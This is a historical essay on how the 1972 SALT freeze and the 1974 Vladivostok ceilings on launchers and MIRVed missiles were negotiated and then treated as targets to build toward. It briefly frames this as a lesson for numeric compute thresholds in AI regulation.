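# Treaty ceilings that became targets: the Vladivostok accord, SALT II and numeric limits on AI

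## What strategic arms limits counted before 1974

The Strategic Arms Limitation Talks (SALT), held from 1969 to 1979, were negotiations between the United States and the Soviet Union over their long-range nuclear weapons. They produced two rounds of numeric limits. In 1972 the two governments froze their numbers of missile launchers for five years. In November 1974, at Vladivostok, President Gerald Ford and the Soviet leader Leonid Brezhnev agreed to limit each country to 2,400 launchers, of which up to 1,320 could be for missiles with multiple warheads. Most of that structure went into the SALT II treaty of 1979. Critics object that such ceilings legitimized a build-up, because they left room to grow and the two countries then treated them as targets.

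The objection now also applies to artificial intelligence, where laws and proposals set numeric thresholds, often in training compute, the number of arithmetic operations (FLOP) used to train a model. Whether a ceiling on weapons restrained anyone depends heavily on what the negotiators chose to count, and they had made most of those choices by 1972.

The main dates:

- **November 1969:** The talks open.
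- **26 May 1972:** President Richard Nixon and Brezhnev sign the Anti-Ballistic Missile (ABM) Treaty, which limits defenses against missiles, and the Interim Agreement, which limits launchers for the missiles themselves. The pair is known as SALT I.
- **3 October 1972:** The Interim Agreement enters into force, by the Federation of American Scientists' dating.
- **21 November 1972:** Talks on a successor, SALT II, begin in Geneva.
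- **November 1974:** Ford and Brezhnev meet at Vladivostok.
- **June 1979:** Brezhnev and President Jimmy Carter sign SALT II. The United States does not ratify it after the Soviet invasion of Afghanistan that December, but according to Atomic Archive's *Strategic Arms Limitation Treaty II* (1979) both governments say they will keep to its limits.
- **1986:** President Ronald Reagan drops that commitment. In the statement on file at the Aerospace Corporation (2021), Reagan says that American forces will answer to the Soviet threat and not to "standards contained in the SALT structure".

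### Launchers, MIRVs and throw-weight

The unit counted was the launcher, or strategic delivery vehicle, of which there are three kinds. A silo for an intercontinental ballistic missile (ICBM) is one launcher. "Intercontinental" means a range above 5,500 kilometers, the shortest distance between the northeastern edge of the mainland United States and the northwestern edge of the mainland Soviet Union, according to the SALT II text at the Federation of American Scientists. Each submarine tube for a submarine-launched ballistic missile (SLBM) is also one launcher, so the 41 American missile submarines of 1972, with sixteen tubes each, had 656 launchers. A heavy bomber is one launcher, however many bombs it carries.

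Negotiators counted launchers because they could check them. Neither government would let the other's inspectors into its missile fields, and Atomic Archive's *Strategic Arms Limitation Treaty I* describes intensive research into ways of verifying limits without access to the other side's territory. That research led both sides to rely on "national technical means", chiefly satellites. Satellites can find silos, which are large and fixed, and submarines, which have to leave a shipyard and return to port, but they cannot count the warheads on a missile inside a closed silo.

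Counting launchers rather than warheads would hardly matter if each missile could strike only one target. That was true until 1970, even of the American Polaris A-3 submarine missile, whose three warheads all came down around a single aimpoint. A MIRV (multiple independently targetable reentry vehicle) is a payload of several warheads, each with its own target. The rocket lifts a small maneuvering stage, the "bus", which releases each warhead on a different trajectory. The American Minuteman III, the first missile to enter service with a MIRV, carried three warheads where its predecessor had carried one. Refitting a silo for it tripled the number of warheads there without changing the launcher count.

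A missile's throw-weight, the useful load it can carry, limits the number and size of its warheads. Soviet missiles had far more throw-weight than American ones. While the Soviet Union had no MIRVs, the extra load meant bigger single warheads. Once Soviet engineers mastered MIRVs, they could divide the same load among warheads aimed at many targets without building new silos. Henry Kissinger, then Nixon's national security adviser, warned the president of this, according to *SALT II*, a chapter of the Pentagon's official history. The fear was that a few hundred large, accurate MIRVed missiles, each able to knock out several American missiles, could destroy most of the Minuteman force in its silos.

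Officials in Washington disagreed about how serious the danger to Minuteman was. The Secretary of Defense's civilian staff considered it a central problem for the talks. The Joint Chiefs of Staff thought a successful strike with the existing Soviet heavy missile would be "extremely difficult, if not impossible", and the Air Force, which operated the Minutemen, considered the threat grossly exaggerated.

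### The 1972 freeze

The Interim Agreement limited ICBM and SLBM launchers and left out bombers altogether. The State Department (1972), sending the text to Nixon for submission to Congress, gave the figures for the day of signature:

| | United States | Soviet Union |
|---|---|---|
| ICBM launchers | 1,054 | about 1,618 |
| SLBM launchers | 656 | 740 |
| Total | 1,710 | about 2,358 |
| Most SLBM launchers allowed after trade-ins | 710 | 950 |

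Ford later rounded the Soviet total to 2,360 in his memoir, excerpted in the Gerald R. Ford Presidential Library's *The Vladivostok Summit Meeting on Arms Control*.

The last row of the table did not raise the totals, because a side could put more missiles to sea only by dismantling an equal number of old launchers. The United States could reach 710 submarine missiles by giving up 54 early ICBMs, and the Soviet Union had to start scrapping old launchers when its 741st submarine tube went out on sea trials. The official commentary in the Aerospace Corporation's copy of the *Interim Agreement* calls the agreement "a holding action", meant to allow time for a fuller treaty.

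"Existing levels" included launchers under construction. The United States had no silos under construction in May 1972 and had not added a strategic missile launcher since 1967. The Soviet Union was in the middle of a large program and could finish every silo it had begun. The level also depended on the date of the freeze. The two sides had roughly equal numbers of ICBMs when the talks began in 1969. Van Cleave (1972), in *Military Implications of the Treaty on the Limitations of Antiballistic Missile Systems*, told a Senate committee that the Soviet Union had about 1,850 ICBM and SLBM launchers built or under construction by May 1971. After another year of negotiation the number was about 2,360, so a freeze would permit some 500 more launchers than it would have a year earlier.

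The limits left out much of what mattered militarily. Both sides could modernize, and the State Department explicitly told Nixon that the agreement did not prevent the United States from fitting Minuteman III and the MIRVed Poseidon submarine missile into existing launchers. The count excluded mobile ICBMs because the Soviet delegation would not include them. The agreement limited throw-weight only indirectly, by barring both sides from converting silos for light missiles into silos for modern heavy ones and from enlarging a silo's dimensions by more than 10 to 15 percent. The delegations never agreed on what "heavy" meant. In 1974 the Soviet Union began replacing its SS-11 missiles with SS-19s, which did not change the launcher count. The Heritage Foundation complained in *SALT I Revisited* (1979) that the SS-19 was more than sixty percent larger in volume than the SS-11.

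The gaps in the limits favored the United States at first. Ford recalled that it had far more long-range bombers and had MIRVed almost half its missiles when the Soviet Union had deployed no MIRVs. The administration gave this answer to anyone who objected that the limits allowed the Soviet Union 2,360 missiles and the United States 1,710.

### The Jackson amendment

Senator Henry Jackson, a Democrat from Washington State and a firm supporter of large defense budgets, did not accept that answer. "You cannot freeze technology," he argued, and in a permanent treaty technology "cannot substitute for numbers." A Baltimore Sun editorial reprinted in the Congressional Record (1972) quotes both remarks. His point is a good one, because the agreement held the Soviet advantage in place but left the Soviet Union free to copy the American ones. William Van Cleave, a professor who had advised the American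 delegation until 1971, objected on political grounds. He thought that approving the figures in Congress would be worse than just living with a larger Soviet force, because it would be "codifying" American inferiority for the whole world to see.

The White House thought this unfair. A message from the president's trip to Moscow, now in the State Department's published records, said that the agreement "confers nothing that the Soviets could not have done" without it, and slowed them down while the United States prepared new programs.

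On 3 August 1972 Jackson offered a substitute for the resolution approving the Interim Agreement. According to the notes to the State Department's *Memorandum of Conversation*, Congress would endorse numerical equality in offensive weapons in any treaty from the next round of talks. It would also warn that Soviet steps endangering American strategic forces, even those the agreement allowed, would be grounds for abrogation. The Soviet ambassador, Anatoly Dobrynin, attacked the text over lunch with Kissinger and asked how Americans would feel if Moscow attached reservations to a document that both leaders had signed. Kissinger said he was neutral, but the Sun's editorial writers believed that the administration had backed Jackson.

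The Senate adopted the amendment by 56 votes to 35 on 14 September (Voteview, *Key Vote 92nd Congress > Senate > Vote 824*). The House accepted the Senate's version by 308 to 4 eleven days later, and the approval became law on 30 September. The amendment did not bind the Soviet Union, but no president could ignore it, because SALT II would be a treaty and need the support of two-thirds of the Senate. Critics were still measuring SALT II against the "1972 Jackson Equality Amendment" in a 1979 broadcast (American Archive of Public Broadcasting, *The United States and SALT*).

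Equality left the level of the ceiling open. Two unequal forces can come under one limit if the larger shrinks, or if the limit is high enough for the larger force and the smaller side is allowed to grow. In the fall of 1972, according to the Defense Department's account, the interagency panel under Kissinger considered equal totals, now including bombers, of 2,200 (the American level), 2,500 (the Soviet level) and about 1,500. Kissinger expected the Soviet level to be the easiest to negotiate but doubted that Congress would pay for the build-up needed to reach it. No treaty would have obliged the United States to own 2,500 launchers, so the cost was a problem only if one assumed that the country should build everything it was allowed to build.

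### When a maximum restrains, records or becomes a target

A maximum can affect the party it binds in three ways. Suppose a country has 100 launchers today and would have 140 in five years without an agreement.

| Ceiling | Launchers after five years | Compared with 140 | Effect of the ceiling |
|---|---|---|---|
| 110 | 110 | 30 fewer | It restrains |
| 150 | 140 | no change | It records the plan |
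| 150 | 150 | 10 more | It becomes a target |

The ceiling of 110 restrains the country even though it is higher than today's force. Headroom, the gap between a ceiling and what a party already has, therefore does not prove that a limit has no effect. A full ceiling also does not prove that anyone treated it as a target. If the ceiling had been 140, the country would have filled it exactly by carrying on as planned. A ceiling is a target only when a party builds toward it because it is the ceiling, and would have stopped lower without it. Telling these cases apart requires knowing what the country would have built without a ceiling, which is 140 in this example but cannot be observed.

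The 1972 dispute was largely about that figure. Administration officials projected that, without an agreement, the Soviet Union would build 1,000 more ICBMs in five years and expand its fleet of modern missile submarines to more than 90. Against that projection, the freeze was a real restraint, since it allowed no new silos and at most 62 such submarines. Van Cleave replied that the projections were new and hard to reconcile with years of official predictions that Soviet construction would soon level off. Measured against the older forecasts, the agreements "do not much change the expected 1975-77 threat". On that view, the freeze set limits that matched what the Soviet Union already planned to build. In 1979 the Heritage Foundation similarly accused Moscow of using SALT I to legitimize a build-up already under way.

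Neither side could prove its forecast. The administration's figure of 1,000 appears to extrapolate from the pace of Soviet ICBM deployment during the talks, which Atomic Archive puts at about 200 a year, over five more years. That is a reasonable estimate unless the program was already near its end. The later deployment of the SS-19 and other MIRVed missiles doesn't settle the question, because it shows where Soviet effort went after new silos were ruled out, not how many silos Moscow would otherwise have built.

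The United States did not build up to its maximum for submarine launchers. It had the right to 710 if it retired old ICBMs, but in August 1974 it still had 656. It responded to the limits by turning to areas the agreement left open. A Pentagon spokesman explained in August 1972 that since SALT ruled out superiority in numbers of missiles, "we are recommending technological superiority". This was substitution, a shift of effort from what the parties counted to what they did not, and it can happen without anyone treating a ceiling as a target.

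The freeze made the third case unlikely because it left almost no room above what each side had built or begun. But an equal ceiling set above the smaller force gives the country with fewer launchers room to add launchers it may never have planned to build.

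## How the Vladivostok numbers were chosen

The limit of 2,400 launchers began as a Soviet figure, and the limit of 1,320 MIRVed missiles as an American one. Each was close to the number that the country ahead in that category already planned to have. Because the United States demanded equal totals, the same limit applied to the country that was behind. The bargaining took seven weeks, from a meeting of the National Security Council on 7 October 1974 to the second day at Vladivostok, 24 November.

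### Forces and plans in October 1974

Kissinger, by then also Secretary of State, opened the October meeting by counting forces. According to the State Department's *Minutes of a Meeting of the National Security Council*, the United States had 1,000 Minuteman missiles, 496 Poseidon and 160 Polaris submarine missiles, and 250 B-52 bombers. It also had about 50 older ICBMs and 200 older B-52s, which it wanted to retire to save money and was keeping only until there was an agreement. That makes a little over 2,150 launchers. *SALT Fact Sheet* (Lodal and Sonnenfeldt, 1974), which Kissinger's staff drafted for newspaper editors two months later, puts the total at 2,300, probably because it counts more old bombers.

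The American force was due to shrink to about 2,000 launchers by the mid-1980s. Ten new Trident submarines would add 240 missiles, and the Air Force wanted about 240 B-1 bombers, but the old Polaris missiles and B-52s would be retired. James Schlesinger, the Secretary of Defense, thought that 250 of the B-52s could easily serve into the 1990s, which would raise the total to about 2,250. These projections were rough, since Kissinger told Ford that the country had "no formal program for the 1980s".

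The Soviet Union had about 2,500 launchers and seemed likely to keep them: 1,400 ICBMs, 950 submarine missiles and 150 bombers.

The United States, by contrast, led in MIRVs. It had roughly 800 MIRVed missiles, if Ford correctly recalled that almost half of its 1,710 missiles carried them. The Soviet Union had almost none. A record in Scowcroft's (1974) *Memorandum for the President* shows that Brezhnev told Kissinger in Moscow that month that Soviet deployment had begun but that the Americans would finish much sooner. Carl Duckett of the CIA had firm evidence of Soviet plans for only 610 MIRVed missiles, all in silos, but Kissinger thought the plan had to be larger. Earlier in the year, the United States had offered to let the Soviet Union keep its lead in launchers until 1979 if it accepted 700 MIRVed missiles against 1,100 American ones. Brezhnev refused, and the Soviet Union proposed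 1,000 against 1,100 instead. American officials unanimously rejected that because it would have stopped their own program at once and given the Soviet Union time to catch up.

Nobody at the October meeting worked out a number of MIRVed missiles from what a war would require. General George Brown, chairman of the Joint Chiefs of Staff, said that the benefits became "academic" beyond about 600 such missiles. When Ford asked why the United States was building so many, Brown replied that someone had done the wrong thing many years ago, and that "we have more MIRV capacity than we need".

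### Equal totals or balanced advantages

Ford could seek an agreement that either set the same limits for both countries, as the Jackson amendment called for, or let each keep the lead it had, with more launchers for the Soviet Union and more MIRVed missiles for the United States.

Schlesinger argued for equal totals. He said that a congressman would see only that the United States had accepted an unequal treaty, and that a treaty running to 1985 should not tie a future government to the smaller number. General David Jones, standing in for Brown at the next meeting, added that allies count tanks without regard to quality and would count missiles the same way, according to the National Security Council (1974) minutes for 18 October.

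Ford was skeptical and asked what use a right to more launchers would be without a program to build them or money from Congress. Schlesinger answered that Congress might not fund the extra launchers, "but we should have rights to them". He also thought using the rights would be cheap, since keeping the B-52s and Polaris submarines alongside the new weapons would bring the force to 2,600 for about a billion dollars a year. Ford said more than once that he would gladly defend an unequal treaty in Congress if it gave the United States 300 more MIRVed missiles than the Soviet Union.

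Kissinger (1974), in *Meeting of the National Security Council*, a set of talking points for 18 October, made the sharpest argument against equal totals. Left to itself, the United States would choose fewer and better launchers, so anyone who objected to a disparity was refusing to accept in an agreement "what we would inevitably do without an agreement". The paper described an unequal option with these limits for 1985:

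- **United States:** 2,000 launchers, of which 1,300 could be for MIRVed missiles.
- **Soviet Union:** 2,200 launchers, of which 1,050 could be for MIRVed missiles.

The American figure of 1,300 came from the existing program. According to the paper, this option would let the United States deploy 736 MIRVed missiles on submarines (the Poseidons plus the ten Tridents) and 550 MIRVed Minutemen, 1,286 in all. By the time Ford sent a proposal to Moscow, the figure had risen to 1,320. The October papers contain no reason for the increase. The new figure is exactly 60 percent of the proposal's launcher total of 2,200, but that may be a coincidence.

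### The Soviet claim to compensation

Moscow had its own reason for rejecting equal totals. American aircraft in Europe and on carriers could reach Soviet territory, and American missile submarines used ports at Rota in Spain and Holy Loch in Scotland. Negotiators called these "forward-based systems". Britain and France also had missile submarines. Apart from the American submarines' missiles, none of these weapons counted as American strategic launchers, and Soviet negotiators wanted either their withdrawal or a larger Soviet total to make up for them. Ambassador Alexis Johnson, who led the American delegation in Geneva, reported in October that the Soviets had added China to the list, as well as geography, because Soviet submarines had to reach the open sea through narrow channels.

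Schlesinger replied that the Soviet Union had 600 medium- and intermediate-range missiles, 400 cruise missiles on submarines and many medium bombers, so the two alliances were about even. Kissinger was less convinced. He said the American systems could hit the Soviet Union, while most of the Soviet ones could not hit the United States. He later wrote that the Soviets "had something of a point".

The claim affected the level of any common limit. If Moscow believed it deserved more launchers than Washington, accepting equality was already a concession, and deep cuts would be a second one.

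### Kissinger in Moscow

Ford decided to ask for equality in both categories, at 2,200 launchers and 1,320 MIRVed missiles. He also asked for a ban on MIRVs for the heaviest missiles. The offers then moved as follows:

| Date and source | US launchers | Soviet launchers | US MIRVed missiles | Soviet MIRVed missiles |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| October, American | 2,200 | 2,200 | 1,320 | 1,320 |
| Late October, Soviet | 2,200 | 2,400 | 1,320 | 1,320 |
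| 13 November, American | 2,200 to the end of 1983, then 2,400 | 2,400 | 1,320 | 1,120 to the end of 1983, then 1,320 |
| 23 November, Soviet | 2,400 | 2,400 | 1,320 | 1,320 |

Kissinger reached Moscow in the last week of October. By his own account, the talks began with "two gory days of battle". He relied on threats for much of his argument, telling Brezhnev on 25 October that without an agreement the United States would build much larger missiles and probably more of them. He recalled the late 1950s, when Americans had feared a "missile gap" and started a huge program, although he thought the Soviet Union had only had about 50 missiles. Brezhnev called that "autosuggestion". Kissinger agreed that in a way it was, but said that this time the US government knew what the Soviet Union was building.

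On the Saturday, after Kissinger had repeated the threat in private, Brezhnev consulted the Politburo, the ruling committee of the Communist Party, and made a counterproposal. Kissinger (1974), in *National Security Council Meeting*, described the terms to his colleagues in December. The Soviet Union would have 2,400 launchers and the United States 2,200 for the life of the agreement. The United States would apparently gain the right to 2,400 only after 1985. British submarine missiles would count against the American total. Brezhnev accepted 1,320 MIRVed missiles for each side but would not accept a limit on how many of them could be heavy.

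The two sides in effect settled the MIRV limit in Moscow, at the American number, a month before the summit. They also began discussing 2,400 there, as a limit on the Soviet Union alone. That was 100 below the existing Soviet force, and Schlesinger had guessed on 7 October that the Soviets might come down to "2,300 or 2,400".

In his reply of 13 November, Ford accepted 2,400 launchers for the Soviet Union and claimed the same number for the United States from the beginning of 1984. Until then, an American lead of 200 MIRVed missiles would offset the Soviet lead of 200 launchers.

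### Two days at Vladivostok

Ford and Brezhnev met on 23 November and first talked on the train from the airfield. Brezhnev said off the record that the negotiations had taken the wrong course. He told Ford that they had achieved no real limitation and that "we have been spurring the arms race further and further", according to the Gerald R. Ford Presidential Library's *Vladivostok Summit* (1974). Ford suggested keeping to specifics and building on the 1972 agreement.

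That evening, at a sanatorium outside the city, the delegations argued over 200 American launchers that neither considered militarily important. Brezhnev would agree to a limit of 2,400 launchers for each country if Ford gave him a private letter promising that the United States would not have the last 200 by 1985. Kissinger refused because a secret letter would be dangerous in American politics and might not bind Ford's successor.

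Brezhnev then asked about an arrangement in which the two sides would have different numbers of launchers and MIRVs for the whole period. According to the State Department record, Kissinger said he would prefer this strategically, because under equal numbers "our last 200 would not be very good systems", useful "perhaps against China or God knows whom" but not against the Soviet Union. He had proposed the same thing to Ford. Ford agreed on the substance but said that he could not sell an unequal treaty at home, and that trying to might bring in a president less interested in détente, the policy of easing relations with Moscow. Andrei Gromyko, the Soviet foreign minister, objected that Soviet leaders would also face questions, about the American bases and the British and French weapons. Ford offered to stop using the base at Rota for nuclear submarines after 1983.

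Brezhnev also asked how the United States could reach 2,400 by 1985 if neither country was allowed to build new silos. Kissinger called it a very good question, "because we ourselves had to think it out". He said the United States would slightly delay the Trident and the B-1 so that it would not have to retire old weapons before 1984 to make room for them. After that, it would keep some of the old B-52s and Polaris submarines alongside the new weapons.

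Brezhnev left the room and, some time after returning, proposed 2,400 launchers and 1,320 MIRVed missiles for each side, available at any time after 1977 and with no letter. "So let's agree and have dinner," he said. Gromyko later called the loss of the 200-launcher lead an enormous concession. The concession was real, but the equal terms also freed the Soviet Union from the lower MIRV limit that Ford's November proposal would have imposed on it from October 1977 to the end of 1983.

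The rest of the summit dealt with limits that the two sides ended up leaving out. The Americans had wanted to limit the Soviets to 180 MIRVed heavy missiles, and the Soviets wanted limits on the missiles that American bombers could carry. On the second morning Ford offered to accept a ban on bomber missiles with ranges above 3,000 kilometers if Brezhnev would accept a limit of 200 MIRVed heavy missiles. Anatoly Dobrynin, the Soviet ambassador, told Brezhnev that the Soviets would not want more than 200 anyway. Brezhnev and Gromyko agreed that this might be true but insisted on keeping the right to have more, and both limits were dropped. Kissinger offered to bet any amount that neither country would use the freedom this left them, and remarked, according to the State Department, that the "weapons designers have won".

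### The terms on paper

Kissinger handed Dobrynin the agreed text on 10 December. The State Department's *Aide-Mémoire* is two pages long and was to guide the drafting of a treaty for the period from October 1977 to the end of 1985. Its main terms were:

- **Launchers:** at most 2,400 for each side, with heavy bombers now included.
- **MIRVs:** at most 1,320 ICBMs and SLBMs with MIRVs, of whatever types each side chose.
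- **Composition:** freedom to mix the kinds of launcher, except that neither side could build new fixed silos for ICBMs. The 1972 limits on enlarging silos stayed.
- **Bombers:** a bomber counted as one launcher if its missiles had ranges of up to 600 kilometers. Each missile with a longer range counted as a launcher by itself.
- **Later cuts:** talks on further limits and possible reductions would begin no later than 1980–81.

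The rule on bombers contained a misunderstanding, or at least wording that both governments could later call a misunderstanding. Ford had spoken of ballistic missiles, but Brezhnev said only "missiles" when he summed up the deal, and Kissinger promised to write it down exactly as Brezhnev had put it. *Memorandum From Jan Lodal of the National Security Council Staff* warned Kissinger that the Soviet draft would therefore also cover the cruise missile that the Air Force was developing. One bomber might carry ten to twenty of these, so a single B-52 could use up twenty of the 2,400. Lodal urged Kissinger to challenge the wording, but the final text kept it.

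### The limits compared with forces and plans

| | United States | Soviet Union |
|---|---|---|
| Launchers in 1974 | about 2,150 to 2,300 | about 2,500 |
| Launchers planned or projected | 2,000 to 2,250 | 2,500 to 2,600 |
| **Launcher limit** | **2,400** | **2,400** |
| MIRVed missiles in 1974 | roughly 800 | very few |
| MIRVed missiles planned or projected | 1,286 or 1,450 | 1,000 to 1,950 |
| **MIRV limit** | **1,320** | **1,320** |

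The launcher limit required the Soviet Union to give up about 100 launchers, which Lodal expected to come from its pre-1964 SS-7 and SS-8 missiles. The United States had to give up none and could deploy 150 to 400 more than it planned. According to the fact sheet for editors, there was "essentially no constraint" on planned American launcher deployments.

How closely the 1,320 limit matched the American MIRV program depends on which version of the program one uses. Kissinger's October total was 1,286, only 34 missiles below the limit. But in December, Lodal and Sonnenfeldt cited a Pentagon plan for 1,450 by 1983, made up of 600 Minuteman IIIs, 480 Poseidons, 216 Tridents and 154 of the MX, a large new ICBM still in development. They said the agreement therefore held the United States about 10 percent below its plans. The administration had to defend the accord, so it had an obvious reason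 to prefer the higher baseline, and most of the extra missiles in that baseline did not yet exist. The limit either roughly matched the American program or cut it slightly, and either way it did not call for more MIRVed missiles than the Pentagon was already thinking of building.

The uncertainty is much larger for the Soviet Union. Its negotiators had been ready to accept 1,000 MIRVed missiles under a five-year agreement, which Kissinger called "their minimum program". His October paper gave 1,000 as the projected Soviet force in one passage and 1,800 as the number expected without an agreement in another. By December the most likely figure was 1,950. The limit was about a third below 1,950 and about a third above 1,000, although a program that had reached 1,000 by 1980 could have kept growing until 1985.

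Aviation Week (1974), an aerospace trade magazine, wrote in an editorial that the accord let both countries do "pretty much what they already contemplated". This was accurate for the United States, but both the claim and the administration's answer to it were guesses about Soviet MIRVs.

### Ford's defense of the numbers

Ford met the National Security Council again on 2 December, annoyed by a hostile editorial in that morning's Wall Street Journal. According to the minutes (National Security Council, 1974), he said he would have liked 1,700 or 2,000 launchers, "but these were negotiations". He took comfort that even the minimum intelligence forecast of Soviet forces was higher than the limit. William Colby, the director of the CIA, said the same was true of MIRVs. According to Kissinger's talking points, the most likely Soviet force without an agreement was 2,600 launchers with 1,950 MIRVed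 missiles, and the largest possible was 3,300 launchers with 3,100 MIRVed missiles.

This was weaker support than Ford thought. The Soviet Union already had about 2,500 launchers, so even a forecast that assumed no further building would exceed 2,400. The MIRV forecasts would have been better evidence, but when Ford asked how much of the material he could release, Colby warned that many of the projections were "judgmental and might be open to attack". Two months earlier, Colby's agency had been sure of only 610.

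Kissinger doubted that the exact level mattered, since both countries could destroy each other many times over at any level. "What difference does it make whether the ceiling was 2400 or 2200," he asked. Schlesinger asked him not to say so in public because the Pentagon was trying to get its budget through Congress. In the same discussion, Ford treated the limit as a level that American forces now had to maintain.

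The administration gave two different reasons for the high MIRV limit. The reason in Ford's prepared remarks was that the Soviets had refused the much stricter limits Washington had sought for over a year. In Kissinger's paper for the same meeting, the reason was that the United States itself could not have accepted a significantly lower number without endangering the Trident. Both can be true, because the stricter limits Washington had sought were chiefly for the Soviet Union. An equal limit of 1,000 would have suited the Soviet "minimum program" quite well, at least for some years, but the United States would have had to give up almost 300 of the missiles in Kissinger's October plan. The American program therefore did at least as much as Soviet resistance to keep the limit high.

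### Why equal limits settle near the larger force

Equality by itself does not favor a high number. The two governments could have agreed on 1,700 each, as Ford wished. But the cost of a low common limit falls almost entirely on the country with more, and that country can refuse. Take one side that plans to have 2,500 launchers and another that plans to have 2,000, which is roughly how things stood in October 1974:

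| Common limit | Larger side must give up | Smaller side may add |
|---|---|---|
| 2,000 | 500 | 0 |
| 2,250 | 250 | 250 |
| 2,400 | 100 | 400 |
| 2,500 | 0 | 500 |

Suppose the larger side values an agreement, for the money it saves or the better relations it brings, as much as 100 launchers. It will then reject any limit below 2,400. The smaller side would prefer a lower limit but will accept 2,400, because it can still keep every launcher it wants. Both sides will therefore sign only a limit between 2,400 and 2,500. The larger side would reject an even split at 2,250, because it would have to give up 250 launchers for an agreement worth only 100 to it.

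A threat by the smaller side to build more launchers could bring the number down. If it would otherwise build up to 3,000, an agreement that stops it is worth much more to the larger side, which might give up perhaps 300 launchers to get one, and a limit of 2,200 becomes possible. Kissinger had described the problem in these terms on 7 October. He thought that 2,500 might be obtainable within a year and that 2,200 to 2,300 was conceivable, but that getting close to 2,000 would take a confrontation and a "massive U.S. build-up" that Moscow could see and not just hear about. Ford did not believe that Congress would pay for a build-up. Congress had just cut the defense budget, and polls showed that more Americans thought military spending was too high than too low. After the summit, Kissinger said that the agreement "could not have been made at any lower level".

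Fred Ikle, the director of the Arms Control and Disarmament Agency, had warned against this outcome at the October meeting. He said an agreement that merely ratified both sides' programs would be "rewarding the Soviet military", and he wanted one that reduced them. Nobody disagreed with him in principle. Ford said of lower levels, "Sure, if we could get them to agree."

The limit on MIRVed missiles was set in the same way, but here the United States had the larger program, so the common limit settled near the American figure and left the Soviet Union room to build. Because each country led in one category, equal limits raised the combined total allowed in both. If the unequal figures in Ford's proposal of 13 November had been kept for the whole period, the two countries together could have had 4,600 launchers and 2,440 MIRVed missiles. Brezhnev raised an arrangement of this kind at Vladivostok,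 and Kissinger would have preferred one. The equal limits allowed 4,800 launchers and 2,640 MIRVed missiles. The extra 200 MIRVed missiles went to the Soviet Union, whose program was just starting. The United States got the extra 200 launchers but had no new weapons planned for them, and it expected to fill the places with bombers and submarines that it had been about to retire.

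## How a permitted maximum became a level to reach

In October Ford had asked what use a right to more launchers would be if nobody planned to build them. By 2 December, eight days after the summit ended, he was treating that right as a duty, telling the National Security Council that the administration now had to "fight to keep our forces up to the agreed level". Kissinger added that a Congress that refused would be "buying perceived inferiority", and that the administration could now reuse all its old arguments for the defense program.

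The accord allowed each side up to 2,400 launchers but did not require either to reach that number, and the American program was well below it. According to the Defense Department's history, Kissinger had told Ford that fall that the program came to only 1,976 launchers. He thought reaching even 2,200 would be expensive and unnecessary, and he did not think 200 extra launchers would give the Soviet Union a meaningful strategic advantage. He still advised Ford to press for equal numbers, because Ford might face a political backlash at home without them.

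### Ford's answers to reporters

Ford gave the public the figures that evening. The first question in the White House's *Press Conference No. 5 of the President of the United States* (1974) came from Helen Thomas of United Press International, who said the pact let the nuclear build-up go ahead and asked how many billions it would cost. Ford replied, "This does not permit an agreed build-up." He said it capped future build-ups and even reduced part of the present one, but that equality, the "keystone" of the program, required adequate military spending.

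Another reporter asked whether the country would therefore spend less on defense the next year. Ford said no, because the United States had an obligation to keep its forces up to 2,400 launchers and 1,320 MIRVed missiles. The reporter pointed out that the country had not yet reached the ceiling, and asked whether Ford meant to stay below it or try to reach it. Ford said he intended to stay below, since that was the agreement, "but we do have an obligation to stay up to that ceiling". He said his budget would keep strategic forces "either up to or aimed at that objective".

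The two halves of the answer are compatible if "below" meant only that the United States would not break the agreement. It would then stay as close to 2,400 as it could without going over, treating the ceiling as a target. Ford had said much the same in private that morning, so he was probably not just improvising under questioning. Late in the press conference, a reporter asked how much it would cost to reach the ceiling and when the country would get there. Ford gave no date, but he did not dispute that the country would reach it. He accepted $18 billion a year as a rough figure for strategic weapons. When asked how long that spending would continue, he said it would last until the two countries negotiated a reduction below 2,400 and 1,320, which implies that only lower ceilings would bring it down.

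### Equality and the fear of looking weaker

Ford justified the obligation by appealing to equality, which can mean equal rights or equal forces. The Jackson amendment had asked for equal limits, and the accord set them without requiring either side to build anything. Equal forces would require the United States to match the actual Soviet force. For launchers, both meanings led to 2,400, because the Soviet Union would have to cut its force from about 2,500 to exactly that number. Some of what Ford called keeping up with the agreed level was therefore keeping up with the Soviet Union. Schlesinger had said in October, before the two sides agreed on a level, that by 1985 it would be difficult for the United States "not to come up to their level".

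This explanation does not work for MIRVed missiles, because the Soviet Union had very few to match in 1974. Ford still included the ceiling of 1,320 in the same obligation. That figure roughly equaled the American program, so for MIRVed missiles the obligation meant carrying out an existing plan.

Kissinger was worried about how a smaller American force would look to others. He had dismissed the exact level as unimportant, and he did not claim that a smaller force would lose a war. He had just come from Beijing, where he thought the accord had helped more than anything else, and he warned that talk of Soviet superiority hurt the United States with the Chinese.

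An agreed number can make this problem worse. Before Vladivostok, an American official could explain that a force of 2,000 launchers was designed differently from the Soviet force, with fewer launchers but more MIRVs and better bombers. Once both leaders had made 2,400 the measure of equality, the same force would be 400 launchers short. Kissinger told the council that if the United States was inferior, "it will be by our own decision, but I wouldn't say that publicly".

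Kissinger was much less concerned about throw-weight, in which Soviet missiles had an advantage of about two to one and for which the accord set no limit. In *The Vladivostok Agreement*, a paper the administration sent to editorial writers and members of Congress, Kissinger (1974) declined to match Soviet throw-weight "simply for the abstract purpose of being equal". He accepted a large inequality in something the accord did not limit but objected to a smaller one in something it did. This suggests that the published number created some of the pressure to build. Some of that pressure must have had another source, because Jackson had demanded equal totals two years before the two sides agreed on 2,400.

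Ford was less relaxed about throw-weight. He told reporters that the United States could remedy the inequality if the military recommended it and Congress funded it. When one asked if he would call that an arms race, he described it as an attempt to achieve equality.

### The budget request and the next summit

The accord came just as Ford was settling the defense budget. Schlesinger wanted $94.6 billion in outlays and the budget office about $93 billion. Ford said he would discuss both the substance of the request and "this question of perceptions related to the agreement". Kissinger wanted at least Schlesinger's figure. But Schlesinger's own reason was inflation, which had left weapons purchases underfunded. The accord therefore strengthened a request he would have made anyway.

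The ceiling was useful mainly as an answer to Congress. In his memoirs, excerpted in Time's *The Detente Dilemma*, Kissinger recalled that in these years opponents attacked every new weapon as overkill, a provocation or a threat to the SALT talks. The last objection would be harder to make against a weapon that fell within limits Brezhnev had already accepted. Kissinger also wrote that the Pentagon, at first wary of SALT, had come to support it because Congress was cutting the defense budget and a ceiling would hold down Soviet forces that the Pentagon could not afford to match. A limit it had wanted as a substitute for spending was now a reason to fund new weapons.

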